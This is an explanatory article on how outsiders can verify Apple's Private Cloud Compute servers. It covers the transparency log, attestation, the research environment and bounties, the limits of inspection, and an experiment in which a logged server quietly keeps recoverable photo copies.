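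It is unclear whether the Google nodes now have all the protections that Apple was phasing in over the summer. As of early December 2026, Apple does not appear to have announced that the work is complete. In June it promised to cover the Google system in a Security Guide update later in the year, and the contents list that ConductAtlas captured by August has no chapter on it. The SOC 3 audit can't be used to check whether the protections are in place, because its period ended in April and it describes only nodes with Apple's own chips.

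## Can outsiders check what the servers run?

Under Apple's fifth requirement, verifiable transparency, the user's device automatically checks each node's software against a public log and gives the key that decrypts a request only to nodes whose software is listed. Researchers analyze the listed software to find out what it does.

The phones' check of the log and the researchers' examination of the software are each of little use without the other. If nobody examined the software, Apple could list a program that saved every prompt, and phones would still send prompts to it. Apple could also publish a harmless program and run a different one if phones didn't check the log.

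### How the device checks a node

Apple says the device compares the measurement in each node's attestation with the releases in the log and encrypts the request's key only to nodes whose measurements match a release. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, so nobody can feasibly build a second program with the same hash.

Apple says nobody can remove a release from the log without detection, and compares the log to the one behind iMessage Contact Key Verification, a feature that helps people confirm whom they are messaging. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains how such logs work, using the one for Google's phones as an example. That log is a Merkle tree, in which every entry has a hash, each pair of hashes is hashed together, and so on up to a single hash at the top. Changing or deleting any entry would change the top hash.

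This structure allows two short proofs. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. If the log has 1,024 entries, anyone who has the entry needs only ten other hashes to recompute the top hash. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older version.

These proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs, one for researchers and another for the phones it wants to deceive. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions, and people would notice only if they compared the top hashes they had received.

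Apple may also list software in the log before publishing it. It promised to publish each image within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant software updates were available, whichever came first. Until then, phones may be using a build that no outside researcher has seen. According to Apple's bounty rules, PCC server software has no beta releases, so researchers don't get the early look they have with iOS. The log already holds the build's measurement, so if Apple later published a cleaned-up version, the mismatch would be visible. But a problem found on day 90 would already have affected people whose requests the build had handled.

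### What Apple promised and what it released

In June 2024, Apple promised an append-only log, the software image of every production build, research tools, some of the security-critical source code and rewards for important findings. It also said the images would include readable copies of the Secure Enclave's operating system and of iBoot, the program that starts the machine. It had not done that for any earlier platform.

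Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access to material for inspecting PCC, then released it publicly on 24 October 2024. The Security Guide explains the components and how the design should withstand various attacks. The Virtual Research Environment (VRE) runs PCC node software in a virtual machine on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 16 GB of memory.

Apple released source code for selected components. One project builds and checks attestations, and another includes privatecloudcomputed, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check. Apple also released the log filter, splunkloggingd, and the code for the VRE tools. This is a small part of the whole. The entire repository was about 1.5 MB in April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open repositories. The licence allows only limited use for 90 days, as Saagar Jha pointed out in a comment that the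 blogger Michael Tsai (2024) reproduced.

Apple set these maximum rewards for PCC in October 2024:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack that exposes request data outside the trust boundary | $250,000 |
| The same kind of exposure, from a privileged network position | $150,000 |
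| Running unattested code, from a privileged network position | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a deployment or configuration fault | $50,000 |

Apple's current list of PCC rewards has the same five amounts. In 2024 Apple called them comparable to its rewards for iOS. It now offers up to $2,000,000, twice the PCC maximum, for remotely taking over the core of an iPhone's operating system without any action by the user.

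To qualify for a reward, a researcher must show how to reproduce an exploitable flaw and keep it private until Apple has released a fix and an advisory. Apple rejects reports of theoretical problems. The programme therefore encourages people to look for ways to break PCC, but it pays nothing for confirming that a release behaves as promised.

### How a researcher inspects a release

Apple's tools support a procedure with six steps:

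1. List the releases. This gives the researcher the set of software that phones should accept, though not which release a particular node is running.

2. Verify the log. The researcher confirms that it is consistent over time and that Apple hasn't removed or rewritten an earlier entry.

3. Download the binaries, the compiled programs that the machine runs, and compare them with the measurements in the log. If they match, they are the files that a node has to be running to pass a phone's check, provided its attestation is honest.

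4. Boot the release in the VRE. The researcher can see which programs start and what they have access to, and can look for things that should be absent, such as a remote shell.

5. Run a demonstration model. The researcher can follow a request through the node and search memory, storage and logs for traces of it afterwards. The models in this test are not the ones Apple uses in production.

6. Debug and modify the software. The researcher can pause a program halfway through a request or give it hostile input. Drinor Selmanaj found CVE-2026-20685 with the VRE, in a program whose source code Apple had published.

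The ordinary programs in the VRE run exactly as they do on a PCC node, but Apple had to adapt the startup process and the kernel (the core of the operating system) to a virtual machine. The VRE also has a virtual Secure Enclave and uses the Mac's graphics processor, so it is good for studying how the software handles a request but much less useful for studying the hardware. For example, a researcher can't use it to test whether someone could extract keys from a real node's Secure Enclave, or whether a node's graphics processor leaves one user's data behind for another program to read. Trail of Bits expected that Apple's custom AI hardware would be difficult, if not impossible, for outsiders to reverse-engineer.

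Apple has promised researchers access to live nodes on Google Cloud, running in a research mode, through its bounty programme, in addition to the binaries and tools. This would let them test real hardware, depending on what the research mode changes.

People outside Apple use the VRE to study PCC. According to Dittmar and colleagues, researchers have also repurposed it to debug iBoot and to run a virtual iPhone.

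### What makes inspection hard

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, identified the main difficulty within days of the announcement. In a thread that Tsai (2024) excerpted on his blog, Green wrote that researchers would get only some of the source code and would have to reverse-engineer the binaries to check for unexpected behavior, which he called "a little suboptimal". Trail of Bits reported that Green was also unsure how much of the machine-learning software Apple would release.

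Dittmar and colleagues had trouble analyzing Apple's binaries in 2026 because the binaries have no symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables. An analyst can see that one unnamed routine calls another but has to work out what each does.

Apple's builds also aren't reproducible, so outsiders can't compile the published source code and get the same binary, byte for byte. A researcher who reads the PCC source therefore can't be sure that it matches what Apple shipped. Even matching source code could mislead, since the token tests by Dittmar and colleagues suggested that a signature check in the published code was switched off in production.

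A researcher can still ignore the source and analyze the binary, which is what the log's measurement covers. But this takes far longer than reading source code, and fewer people have the skills to do it.

Outsiders also need to inspect the program on the user's device, because Apple writes it and it carries out the log check. An iOS update that skipped the check would remove the protection even if every server binary were clean. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that the versions they studied used the PCC protocol, but someone would have to repeat at least part of that work after each update.

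### Apple controls the keys

Tsai asked in June 2024 how anyone could tell whether the binary in the log was the one running on the node. Apple's answer is attestation, but it works only if the key that signs the attestation belongs to a genuine node, and Apple issues the certificate used to confirm that. Trail of Bits therefore thought attestation gave users only limited guarantees, as Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

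A commenter in Tsai (2024) described how Apple could abuse this position. Apple could generate a key outside the manufacturing process and record it as belonging to an Apple chip. Whoever held that key could attest that a node was running an approved release while it ran something else. Phones would accept the node, and researchers would find nothing wrong with the published binary because the node would not be running it.

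As the commenter acknowledged, all remote attestation has this weakness, because somebody has to vouch for the hardware keys. On PCC's original nodes, though, Apple vouches for the chips and also writes and approves the software, runs the log and makes the phones that check it. The signing ceremonies and outside audits should make it hard for a few employees to forge a certificate, but they would protect users much less if Apple itself decided to deceive them. On Google Cloud, some components also need attestation through a second vendor's hardware, but Apple still fully controls which PCC software its devices trust.

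### A program that passes the checks and keeps the photo

A program can misuse data even if its attestation is accurate and it appears in the log. A recent experiment shows how, using a task that Apple has newly added to PCC.

Apple (2026) announced Apple Reference Image on 15 September. It is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max for photographs that need to serve as evidence. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels as it captures them, and Apple's timestamps set the earliest and latest times the photo could have been taken. Raw pixels need a lot of processing before anyone can view them, and compromised software on the phone could alter the picture at that stage. The phone therefore uploads the signed capture to PCC, which checks it and develops it into a finished image. Apple's signing service then signs the result.

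*Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that experts can verify that PCC doesn't alter the picture because they can examine the software that processes it. Apple also says that nobody, including Apple, can see the data during processing. Its claims about the authenticity of photographs, as well as about privacy, now depend on verifiable transparency.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested whether checks of this kind can rule out hidden learning from the photographs. They wrote two small servers in Python, with a simulated attestation and transparency log. Both servers resized a photograph and returned it as a JPEG, but one also used the photograph to train a tiny neural network for one step and stored part of the result. They put both programs in the log. A client accepted a server's response only if the attestation was valid and the server's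 measurement was in the log.

The researchers sent 27 photographs to each server. Both servers passed every check and returned byte-identical JPEGs. When the researchers removed the training program from the log, the client rejected it, so the checks were working. Responses took roughly 9 to 12 milliseconds, and the training server's median response was at most about 2 milliseconds slower.

The stored data was a gradient, a set of numbers that training uses to adjust a model's parameters. In the first layer of this network, neuron *i* multiplies the pixel values *x* by its weights *W_i* and adds a number *b_i*, called the bias. If *L* is the network's error, then:

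∂L/∂W_i = (∂L/∂b_i) · x

So the gradient for the weights is the picture with every pixel multiplied by the same number. The server also stored that number, so dividing the gradient by it gives back the picture. For example, if a pixel is 0.5 and the multiplier is 3, the server stores 1.5, and 1.5 divided by 3 is 0.5.

The network worked on a 64×64 version of each photograph, which has 12,288 colour values. At four bytes each, these take up 48 KB, the same size as the stored gradient. Husain and Nguyen recovered every value to within 6×10⁻⁸, a rounding error. The server had in effect kept an uncompressed copy of the 64×64 picture.

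Exact recovery depended on this type of first layer and on computing each gradient from a single photograph. Gradients from ordinary training usually combine many examples, so they would generally be harder to turn back into pictures. But this program was enough for the experiment, which required only one that could pass the checks and keep a usable copy.

The client had identified both programs correctly, but attestation only establishes which program is running. The client can't learn from a hash what that program does with a photograph. Husain and Nguyen quote a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz that makes the same point about an email program. A computer can prove that it is running Outlook 5.1, but the user still has to trust the vendor about how Outlook behaves.

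The result shows less about PCC itself. Husain and Nguyen used neither PCC nor the VRE, and they don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs. They also put the training program in the log without anyone inspecting it. On PCC, Apple would have to publish the binary, and code for computing gradients would look out of place in a program that develops photographs. A competent analyst would have a reasonable chance of finding that code, though possibly only after the 90-day delay.

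Apple would also have trouble collecting the stored data. The test server wrote its gradients to an ordinary disk, whereas a PCC node makes its stored data unreadable at every restart and restricts what can leave. Any hidden way to send the data out would have to be in the published software or its settings. For Reference Image, however, PCC does send Apple sensor identifiers and some of the photo's metadata, according to Husain and Nguyen's account of Apple's privacy notice. A reviewer would need to check that nothing derived from the pixels is sent with them.

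The case that outsiders can't fully check a release is strongest for the parts that are not ordinary code. A model's weights can produce complicated behaviour that depends on the input, without containing any instructions an analyst would recognise. Configuration and data files can also change what a program does. Reproducible builds and complete source code would not be enough to show what all of these do together.

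Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple turn off persistent storage and outbound connections for the photo program, except where the program needs them and independent reviewers have audited them. They also want Apple to document exactly what leaves PCC and what it keeps. These limits would be easier to check than a promise not to learn from the pictures, because a reviewer doesn't need to understand everything a program computes to confirm that it has no permission to save or send data.
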